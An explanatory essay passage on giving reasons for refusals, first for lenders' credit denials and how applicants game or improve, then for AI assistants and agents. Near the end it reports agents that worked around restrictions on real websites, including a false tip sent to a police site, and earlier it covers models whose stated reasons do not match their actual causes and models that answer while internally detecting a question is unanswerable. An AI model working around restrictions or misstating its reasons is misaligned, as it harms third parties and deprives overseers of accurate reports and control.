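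The lender doesn't control what people believe, though. If the rumored bar is 53, applicants from 47 to 49 fake their way to 53 and get loans, and qualified applicants from 50 to 52 spend a total of 6 on points they didn't need. The lender still does better than if it had announced the bar, because it approves three bad risks instead of six.

Secrecy does the most damage when the lender has already raised the bar to allow for faking. With a secret bar of 56 and a rumor of 53, applicants who score 50 to 52 fake their way to 53 and fail. Those who score 53 to 55 think they are safe, do nothing, and fail too. The lender turns away all six, though they are good risks and it would have approved them if it had announced the bar.

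*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem with applicants who try to work out a hidden rule, for instance from the results of earlier applicants. The "price of opacity" is the extra error the lender makes because applicants respond to their guess instead of the real rule. The paper gives a condition under which it is always positive, so a lender interested only in accuracy should publish its rule. This result is about rules designed to withstand gaming, like the bar of 56. Secrecy does not always backfire, as the secret bar of 50 shows.

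Lenders also want to protect their models from competitors. In *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior*, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2020) point out that someone could reconstruct an entire policy by posing as many different applicants and collecting the explanations. Lenders therefore have a reason to limit how many explanations one person can request, but little reason to refuse a real applicant a single explanation.

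These models leave out another harm of secrecy because they assume that the lender's data are correct. A person whose file contains someone else's unpaid bill is not trying to game the system and needs to know that an unpaid bill was the reason for the decision. Colorado's law is aimed at this problem.

### Choosing advice that people will follow

Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez treat applicants' reactions as an opportunity. If a bank tells a customer that reducing her credit card debt by 20% would get her the loan, she may do it, and the bank gains a safer borrower. They ask which counterfactual explanations a lender should give to make the most money.

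In their model, the lender gives each refused applicant one explanation, which describes a profile it would approve. The applicant doesn't know the lender's policy or anyone else's explanation, and adopts the profile if the change costs no more than the loan is worth. The lender earns P − γ on each loan, where P is the probability of repayment and γ is the probability at which the lender breaks even.

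Suppose γ is 0.70, the loan is worth 1 to the applicant, and the applicant's present chance of repaying is 0.60. Paying off a little debt would cost the applicant 0.3 and raise the chance to 0.72. Paying off a lot would cost 0.8 and raise it to 0.85. The applicant would do either to get the loan. The lender earns 0.02 if the applicant pays off a little and 0.15 if the applicant pays off a lot, so it recommends paying off a lot and doesn't mention the smaller repayment. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez defend this by arguing that the larger change probably leaves the applicant better off in the long run. That may be true of debt, but the applicant might have preferred to choose between the two.

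When the lender can also change its policy, the best policy turns away some people who are already good risks. An applicant with a 0.72 chance of repaying would be profitable, but if that applicant can reach the profile with a 0.85 chance, the lender earns more by refusing and recommending that profile. This resembles the bar of 56, except that here the applicant's effort makes repayment more likely.

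Finding the best set of explanations is NP-hard. Under a fixed policy, a simple method that adds the most useful explanation at each step is guaranteed to earn at least 63% of the best possible profit. If the lender also chooses the policy, a randomized version is guaranteed at least 37%. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez tried both methods on records from LendingClub, an online lender, and on credit card data, allowing 20 explanations for 400 types of applicant and 160 for 3,200. Both methods earned the lender more than giving no explanations or recommending the easiest change. The randomized method kept a clear advantage on the LendingClub data even when many applicants also saw an explanation meant for someone else.

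In the credit card data, better explanations alone led few people to improve, partly because nobody can erase a history of late payments. Many more improved when the lender could also change its policy. The most profitable set also left out customers over 60 until the team reserved some explanations for each age group.

All these gains depend on the assumption that nobody games the system, meaning that anyone who reaches a profile repays as often as the people who already had it. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez acknowledge that this assumption is likely to fail in practice, because a profile leaves out some of the causes of repayment.

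### Why a lender might give no advice

*To Give or Not to Give?* (Chen, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. Refused applicants can follow the lender's advice and become better risks, or lie by copying the profile of someone the lender would approve. They learn such profiles from each other, for example on an online forum. Advice is especially useful to a liar because it describes a profile that only just passes, which is usually the easiest to imitate.

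An applicant picks the cheaper option, or does nothing if both cost more than the loan is worth. The lender gains 1 from each repaid loan and loses 1 from each default. It therefore wants to give advice to people who will follow it, without giving others too many profiles to copy.

Chen and colleagues simulated this with data on law students, incomes and German borrowers. They ran each setting 100 times, and each approved or recommended profile had a 0.7 probability of becoming public. As the lender advised a larger share of refused applicants, the share who lied generally rose and the share who actually improved fell. A lender that cares only about profit will therefore often withhold advice from most applicants.

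That hurts honest applicants, who must find a harder way to qualify or give up. It may not stop the lying either, because approved applicants can still share their profiles. For an applicant who gets no advice, lying may be the only feasible option. In the simulations, the burden also fell unequally on groups divided by race, sex or age.

Chen and colleagues suggest subsidizing improvement, for instance through free financial training. If improving costs an applicant 0.7 and lying costs 0.5, the applicant lies. A 40% subsidy lowers the cost of improving to 0.42, so the applicant improves. In the simulations, large subsidies reduced lying and narrowed the gaps between groups. Smaller subsidies sometimes widened the gap in who improved, because they helped only people who could already improve at low cost.

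The simulations drew the costs of lying and improving at random, so they show that withholding advice can be profitable, but not how often it is or how much real applicants would lie. In the United States, a lender may withhold advice on how to qualify but must give reasons for a denial, so it cannot withhold as much as the model allows.

### Advice that does not backfire

An explanation can also hurt an applicant who believes it. Suppose an applicant reads a bank's explanation and expects that closing two credit cards would save $100 in interest. Closing them would cost $60 in lost benefits, so it looks worthwhile. If it saves only $40, the applicant ends up $20 worse off.

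Vo, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, call a response non-harmful if it leaves the person at least as well off as doing nothing. They prove that a simplified version of a model can be safe for everyone only if it never exaggerates the benefit of a change. Popular methods such as LIME, which approximates a model with a simple formula around one case, do not guarantee this. In a simulation with 100 people, LIME led 95% to make themselves worse off, and a Taylor expansion, which is a more flexible approximation, led 49% to do so.

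Vo and colleagues recommend naming one action and its exact result, such as "If you close two cards, you will save $40." The applicant can compare $40 with $60 and leave the cards open. In the simulation, such recommendations harmed nobody, even when the team chose them at random. This follows from the model's assumptions that people know their own costs and either take the recommended action or do nothing. Real applicants might close one card and hope for half the saving.

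The team also trained a model and its recommendations together on the German credit data. The combination scored 0.90 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, while standard counterfactual explanations scored 0.84 to 0.86. The simulated applicants followed 84% of its recommendations and all of the standard ones.

"Non-harmful" means only that a recommendation doesn't harm the applicant. A recommendation that someone could easily pretend to follow would qualify, even though the lender would bear the loss. The promise also has to hold until the applicant has followed the advice. If an applicant spends six months paying off debt and the bank changes its model in the meantime, following the advice may harm the applicant after all. A bank that recommends an action should therefore say how long the offer stands.

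### Do people game or improve?

There is little field evidence on this question, and none of these three studies observed real applicants. The closest experiments tested other kinds of disclosure, and their results were mixed.

In *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (2021), Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman report an experiment with more than 400,000 student loan borrowers. Reminders that they could look at their credit scores made them slightly less likely to fall behind on payments, and their scores rose a little. That looks like real improvement, since lenders want borrowers to pay on time.

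In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight describe more gaming, this time in Kenya. They paid people according to how an algorithm classified their phone use, and people changed how they used their phones to earn more. A rule that allowed for the cost of such changes worked better than one that did not. But the participants risked nothing by gaming the algorithm, unlike a borrower who forges a payslip and could be prosecuted.

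Neither experiment gave refused applicants a reason, so neither shows what share of them would cheat. A lender could learn more from its own records. Suppose 400 people get loans after following its advice and 9% of them default, compared with 5% of a much larger group who had the same scores from the start. The margin of error on the 9% is about 3 percentage points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. Gaming might explain it, but so might hidden risks among people who were refused the first time. To separate the two, the lender could give extra advice to a random half of refused applicants and compare repayment among those in each half who later get loans, although the advice may also change who reapplies.

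### What each reason invites

How easily people can game an explanation depends on the reason it gives:

| Reason in the notice | Honest response | Gaming | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We need more proof of income" | Send full records | Send only the best months | Specify the months |
| "Debt must be below 36% of income" | Pay off debt | Move debt elsewhere for a few weeks | Average the debt over several months |
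| "Length of residence" | Wait | Give an old address | Compare it with other records |
| "Age of automobile" | Buy a newer car | Borrow a relative's car | Stop scoring the car |

A request for more data is easy to game because the applicant chooses what to send. Suppose a freelancer earns $2,000 a month for nine months of the year and $4,000 a month for the other three. The average is $2,500 a month, but the best three payslips show $4,000. The lender can prevent this by asking for payslips from twelve consecutive months, which also makes it clear to honest applicants what to send.

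Telling applicants the exact threshold encourages them to aim just past it. Someone at 38% who pays off enough debt to reach 35.9% has improved slightly, but may be no safer than someone at 36.1%. The lender can check for an unusual number of applicants just below the limit. It can also make the decision less abrupt, for example by offering smaller loans to people near the limit, so that a tenth of a point matters less.

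Verification can deter faking without raising the bar for honest applicants. In the earlier example, suppose the lender returns to a bar of 50 and checks enough applications to catch a quarter of the people who fake. Those it catches lose the loan and receive a penalty worth 20. An applicant at 49 would then spend 1 on faking for a 75% chance of gaining 6 and a 25% chance of losing 20, an average loss of 1.5. As a result, nobody fakes, and qualified applicants can get the loan without faking.

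Checks can penalize truthful people by mistake, though, which is partly why Chen and colleagues prefer subsidies. If the lender wrongly accuses 2% of honest applicants, each person accused loses a loan worth 6 and pays the penalty of 20. The average loss is 0.52 per honest applicant, but the few who are accused bear all of it. A lender that verifies applications should let people contest the finding before it imposes a penalty, or refuse the loan and impose none.

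Gaming is less of a problem when the stated reasons are causes of repayment, because an applicant who changes them becomes a better risk. Paying off debt frees money for future payments, but buying a newer car doesn't. An applicant who follows the notice in good faith and borrows to buy one may become a worse risk. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez cite work by Miller and colleagues arguing that telling gaming from improvement requires knowing how all the relevant factors affect the outcome. Lenders rarely know that much, but they can often tell that a car's age is unlikely to be a cause of repayment.

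If the car's age was a principal reason for the denial, Regulation B requires the lender to include it in the notice, so the lender can't make its reasons more useful just by rewriting the notice. It has to build its model from factors worth changing, and may have to accept slightly less accurate predictions.

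## An AI assistant that turns down a request

An AI assistant that turns down a request usually has no record of what led to the refusal, unlike a lender with a points system, who can look up which factors counted against an applicant. The assistant's language model writes the reason for a refusal the same way it writes everything else, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The reason may be correct, but the assistant doesn't get it by inspecting the mechanism that produced the refusal.

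When a Seldonian algorithm rejects a candidate and reports an upper bound above zero, that bound is the actual reason for the rejection. But suppose an assistant declines to edit a letter and explains that it contains a stranger's home address. The user can't tell from the reply whether the address caused the refusal, or whether the model reacted to an angry phrase elsewhere in the letter and then produced a plausible reason.

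### Does the stated reason match the cause?

Language models can explain an answer with sensible reasons that had little to do with why they gave it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a series of examples in which the correct answer was always A. The models became more likely to choose A, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of 13 reasoning tasks.

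There is less evidence about refusals, but the order of events gives some reason to doubt a model's explanations of them. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi point out in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) that a chat model that doesn't reason in writing first has to decide whether to refuse before it produces its first token, so any reason it gives comes after the decision. The reason can still describe the cause correctly, as people sometimes can when they explain a snap judgment, but writing it had no influence on the decision.

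Reasoning models write a chain of thought, a long stretch of working, before they reply. Yamaguchi and colleagues studied four open-source reasoning models and found that the chain of thought affects whether the model refuses. When they held one chain of thought fixed and let the model write only the final reply, whether it refused varied much less from run to run.

A model that gives a reason for refusing did not necessarily weigh arguments and reach a conclusion. In some distilled models, which developers had trained to imitate another model's output, small differences in the first sentence of the chain of thought could fully determine whether the model refused. A user might then read a reason about the content of the request, even though the model would have answered if that first sentence had been slightly different.

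Users often can't inspect a model's chain of thought. According to the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI hides the chain of thought of some models, so users see only the final reply and perhaps a summary of the reasoning. OpenAI does this because the hidden text may contain material that breaks its rules and because competitors could learn from it.

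A developer can test a stated reason by removing what it names. In the letter example, the developer submits the original 20 times and a version without the address 20 times. If refusals fall from 18 to 1, the address mattered. If they fall from 18 to 16, the difference could easily be chance, and something else probably caused most of the refusals. The developer should also try deleting an unrelated line, because any edit might change the result.

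Reasons also matter during training. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divides the sample refusals that developers use in safety training into a statement that the model won't help and a rationale, then compares models trained on the statements, the rationales or both. Models trained on rationales alone complied more often with requests that only look harmful, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. So did models trained on refusals that were specific to the request. Training on good reasons seems to reduce mistaken refusals, even if the reason the model later gives a user isn't the real one.

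### "Cannot", "should not" and "do not know enough"

*Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) was an early attempt to sort refusals by cause. It mainly separates requests that a model cannot carry out from those it should not carry out. The study split these into 16 categories and had people label more than 8,600 examples from public training data. Companies keep most such data private, so outsiders knew little about what kinds of refusal the companies' models had learned from. The mix of refusals in training data affects how safely a model behaves and how often it makes things up.

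A third cause, missing information, needs separate treatment because the user can often supply what is missing in the next message. Suppose someone asks an assistant to cancel a hotel booking:

| Cause | What is wrong | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot | The assistant has no access to the hotel's system | Give it access, or call the hotel |
| Should not | The booking belongs to someone else | Ask that person to cancel it |
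| Does not know enough | The user has two bookings and hasn't said which | Name the booking |

"I can't cancel that booking" would be a natural reply in all three cases, and it wouldn't help the user choose between these steps.

OpenAI's sample refusals describe rules as a lack of ability. In one, a developer has told the assistant to use only metric units, and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. The recommended reply begins "I can't answer in miles" and gives the distance in kilometers, though the model could easily do the conversion. OpenAI also recommends "can't" for declining to write explicit sexual content, and criticizes "won't engage with content like that" because it may sound judgmental. "Can't" is more polite, but a user who believes it may look for a more capable assistant when they only need one with different settings.

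Under the 2025 Spec, an assistant could sometimes claim ignorance when a rule was the real reason it didn't answer. A developer could tell a bot to say that it didn't know which model it was based on. When even a refusal would confirm dangerous or explicitly confidential information, the assistant was supposed to reply as if it had never had that information, though OpenAI expected such cases to be extremely unlikely in normal use. OpenAI ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a good answer, a refusal, a lie by omission, an outright lie, and revealing the secret.

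Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the equivalent document for the Claude models, is stricter about this. Claude may withhold information but should basically never lie about it. That makes "I don't know" more useful to the user, because it shouldn't also mean "I'm not allowed to tell you".

### Recognizing a question that has no answer

An assistant can explain that it lacks information only if it notices the gap. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 20 data sets of questions that a model should not answer outright. Some have no known answer, and others rest on a false premise, leave out a necessary detail, depend on personal judgment, or need more recent information than the model has. For example, "How long should I roast it?" leaves out what is being roasted.

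Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 leading language models. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones at recognizing questions they should decline to answer, and extra training in reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. The drop also appeared in mathematics and science, the subjects in which developers train reasoning models most heavily. Careful instructions helped, but the team did not think this solved the underlying problem.

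One likely cause is how developers score the training problems. Suppose a model gets 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. If it has a 10% chance of guessing correctly, it earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting it can't tell. If developers instead deducted 1 point for a wrong answer, guessing would earn an average of −0.8, and the model would do better to abstain. This is the same trade-off that sets a classifier's threshold for rejecting a case.

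A model may also detect that information is missing and not report it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) studies how reasoning models respond to unanswerable questions, such as math problems that leave out a necessary condition. The models' internal signals indicated whether a problem was solvable, but the models often didn't report this and answered anyway. The study proposes monitoring these signals and prompting the model to abstain. If that works reliably, a developer could base the message "I don't have enough information" on a measurement, which would be closer to a certificate than anything the model writes about itself.

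Both studies are from mid-2025, and models have improved so much since then that the failure rates may be quite different now. In August 2026, OpenAI also revised its instructions to clarify how its assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). Those changes cover two of the three causes in the hotel example, though an instruction to admit a limit helps only when the model recognizes that limit.

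### What developers require

Until 2025, OpenAI trained ChatGPT's models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains why this worked badly when the intention was unclear. A question about biology or computer security may be harmless to answer in general terms but dangerous to answer in detail. If the model can only comply fully or refuse, it will either deny a student a harmless answer or give an attacker dangerous details.

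Yuan and colleagues propose training the model to keep its output safe instead of judging the person. The assistant answers fully, answers partially, or clearly refuses and says what else it can do. OpenAI used this approach for GPT-5. Yuan and colleagues report that it made the model safer and more helpful, and that the remaining failures were less severe.

OpenAI added safe completion to the Model Spec in September 2025. Under the version published that October, the assistant should usually explain briefly why it can't answer fully, then provide as much as the rules permit. If the user has stated an illegal purpose, a plain refusal is enough. In one example, someone wants to copy a doctor's signature so that an insurer will approve a claim faster. The recommended reply gives no reason for declining, presumably because the reason is obvious, but offers to explain how to appeal the insurer's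 decision.

In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic says that Claude should make clear when it is declining all or part of a task, but does not have to say why. Claude must not secretly do worse work while implying that it is doing its best. Anthropic compares this approach to being a "transparent conscientious objector". Even when a company that builds on Claude restricts what Claude may discuss, Claude should by default tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere.

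| | OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2025 | Anthropic's constitution, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Must the assistant disclose that it is declining? | Yes, except in rare cases involving confidential or dangerous information | Yes |
| Must it give the reason? | Usually, in brief | No |
| May it withhold the reason? | Yes, for instance if the user states an illegal purpose or the reason is confidential | Yes, when this seems prudent |
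| May it do part of the task? | Yes, as much as the rules permit | Yes, if it is open about what it leaves out |

The difference matters most when an assistant does part of a task. Suppose a user asks for a summary of ten documents and the assistant declines to cover one of them. Under either set of rules, it should tell the user that the summary covers nine. Otherwise, the user may rely on the summary for a decision that depends on the tenth. Under OpenAI's rule, the user would usually also learn why the assistant left that document out.

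OpenAI's rule on explaining refusals was only a guideline, the lowest of its five levels of authority. Developers and users could override it, even without meaning to. OpenAI had a firmer rule for material it removed to comply with local law, beyond its own limits. The model had to state in every affected reply what type of information had been removed and why, without revealing the information itself. Users could then tell a legal restriction from a gap in the model's knowledge.

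OpenAI revised the Spec again on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that it organized the document around five values because models increasingly face situations that their instructions don't cover. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Constantin reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) that the revision also drops most of the detailed rules on style.

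The rule on explaining refusals was among the style guidelines, so its 2025 wording may no longer apply. The general approach has probably changed less. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the two versions and finds them similar in philosophy and in practice. But a developer whose product depends on the promise of a brief reason for refusing should check the current text.

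These documents also describe how the companies want their models to behave, which may differ from how the models do behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as a target for the company's models. In the 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI acknowledges that the models in its products do not yet fully match it.

### What models write and how people react

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) sorts the reasons that language models give when they refuse. The models fully or partly complied with 21% of the study's requests. Safety filters blocked another 2%, and the models declined the remaining 77% in a message to the user. Three older models usually gave no reason: GPT-4o in 92% of its refusals, Llama-3.1-8B in 77% and Llama-3.1-70B in 68%.

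The other models usually gave a reason, often a criticism of the request. They seldom pointed to guidelines or their own limits. Such criticism is close to the tone OpenAI tries to prevent, and it gives an honest user little to act on. Someone told that a request is "harmful" has to guess whether the topic, the level of detail or a single word was the problem.

Experiments suggest that people dislike unexplained refusals, whatever the cause. Wester, Schrills and colleagues compared several styles of refusal in *"As an AI language model, I cannot"* (2024), with one study on requests a model technically couldn't fulfill and another on requests its policies ruled out. Participants found short refusals without a reason more frustrating than the other styles, and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked refusals that steered them toward something the assistant could do.

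A larger study, *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), found a similar preference for partial help. Its 480 participants rated 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. Compared with a full answer, a direct refusal lowered positive ratings, such as satisfaction and helpfulness, by 2.4 to 3.7 points and raised ratings of frustration and disturbance by 1.6 to 2.9 points. Giving general information without details that someone could act on reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a direct refusal. The user's motive for asking barely affected satisfaction.

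These ratings are useful to a company that wants people to keep using its product, but they don't show whether a refusal was good. A false but friendly reason might score well, and so might a partial answer that left out the one fact the user needed, as long as the user didn't notice. The ratings measure willingness to use the assistant again, but not whether people found help elsewhere or corrected a mistake in their request. To find that out, researchers could give people a task the assistant will first decline for a fixable reason, such as a missing date, and count how many finish it after reading each version of the refusal.

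A very detailed explanation can also help someone with bad intentions reword a request until the assistant accepts it, so an assistant may have to give honest users less detail than they would like.

Naming a public rule avoids much of this problem. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks why the assistant won't help write explicit erotica. The recommended reply attributes the refusal to a company policy and cites the published document that discusses it. The user learns nothing about how the model detects such requests, but can check whether the policy exists and covers the case. The citation doesn't prove that the policy caused the refusal, but it gives the user grounds to complain if the policy permits the request.

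### An agent that can't finish the job

An assistant that only writes text can end its reply after a refusal. An agent, which also takes actions such as sending email or filling in forms, may run into an obstacle partway through a task and look for a way around it. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

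Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July, and that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. If Claude had declined to send the tip and explained the restriction, a person could have decided whether to ask the website's owner for permission, change the task or drop it.

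Developers' rules allow agents to stop. Anthropic's constitution lets Claude simply report that it can't see a way to do a task as specified, which it calls much better than undermining a safeguard. Under OpenAI's 2025 Spec, an agent that can't finish within the limits it agreed with the user must notify the user and ask for approval. If it has already broken a rule, it must stop at once and alert a person. Microsoft's draft code of conduct requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned a revision to guide development from 2027.

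Anthropic's report suggests that written permission is not always enough, although some of the models, including Haiku 4.5, came out before the January constitution. An agent may also have learned in training that only finished tasks count. Suppose it earns 1 point for finishing and nothing for stopping, but loses 5 points instead if someone catches it breaking a restriction, which happens 10% of the time. Working around the restriction earns 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 points on average, so stopping scores worse. If an accurate report of the obstacle earned 0.5 points, the agent would do better to stop and report it.

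Rewarding an agent for stopping can make it give up too often. If it earns 0.5 points for any report of failure, it will give up on every task that it has less than an even chance of completing, much as an algorithm that always returns NSF is trivially safe. The developer should therefore give credit only when the obstacle was real, and check the agent's explanation against a log of what it tried. An agent has an advantage here over an assistant that only writes text. Its stated reason is also generated text, but if it reports that a website denied it access, the developer can look in the log to see whether it visited the site and what response it received.

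An agent that stops partway through a task also has to explain what it has already done. OpenAI gives the example of an assistant that books a business trip to London with a budget of $4,000. Suppose it buys nonrefundable flights and then finds that the only suitable hotel would bring the total to $4,300. It should not book the hotel without permission, but if it says only "I can't complete this booking", it leaves out the most important facts, that the flights are already paid for and that the user may have only a few hours to approve another $300 before someone else takes the room.
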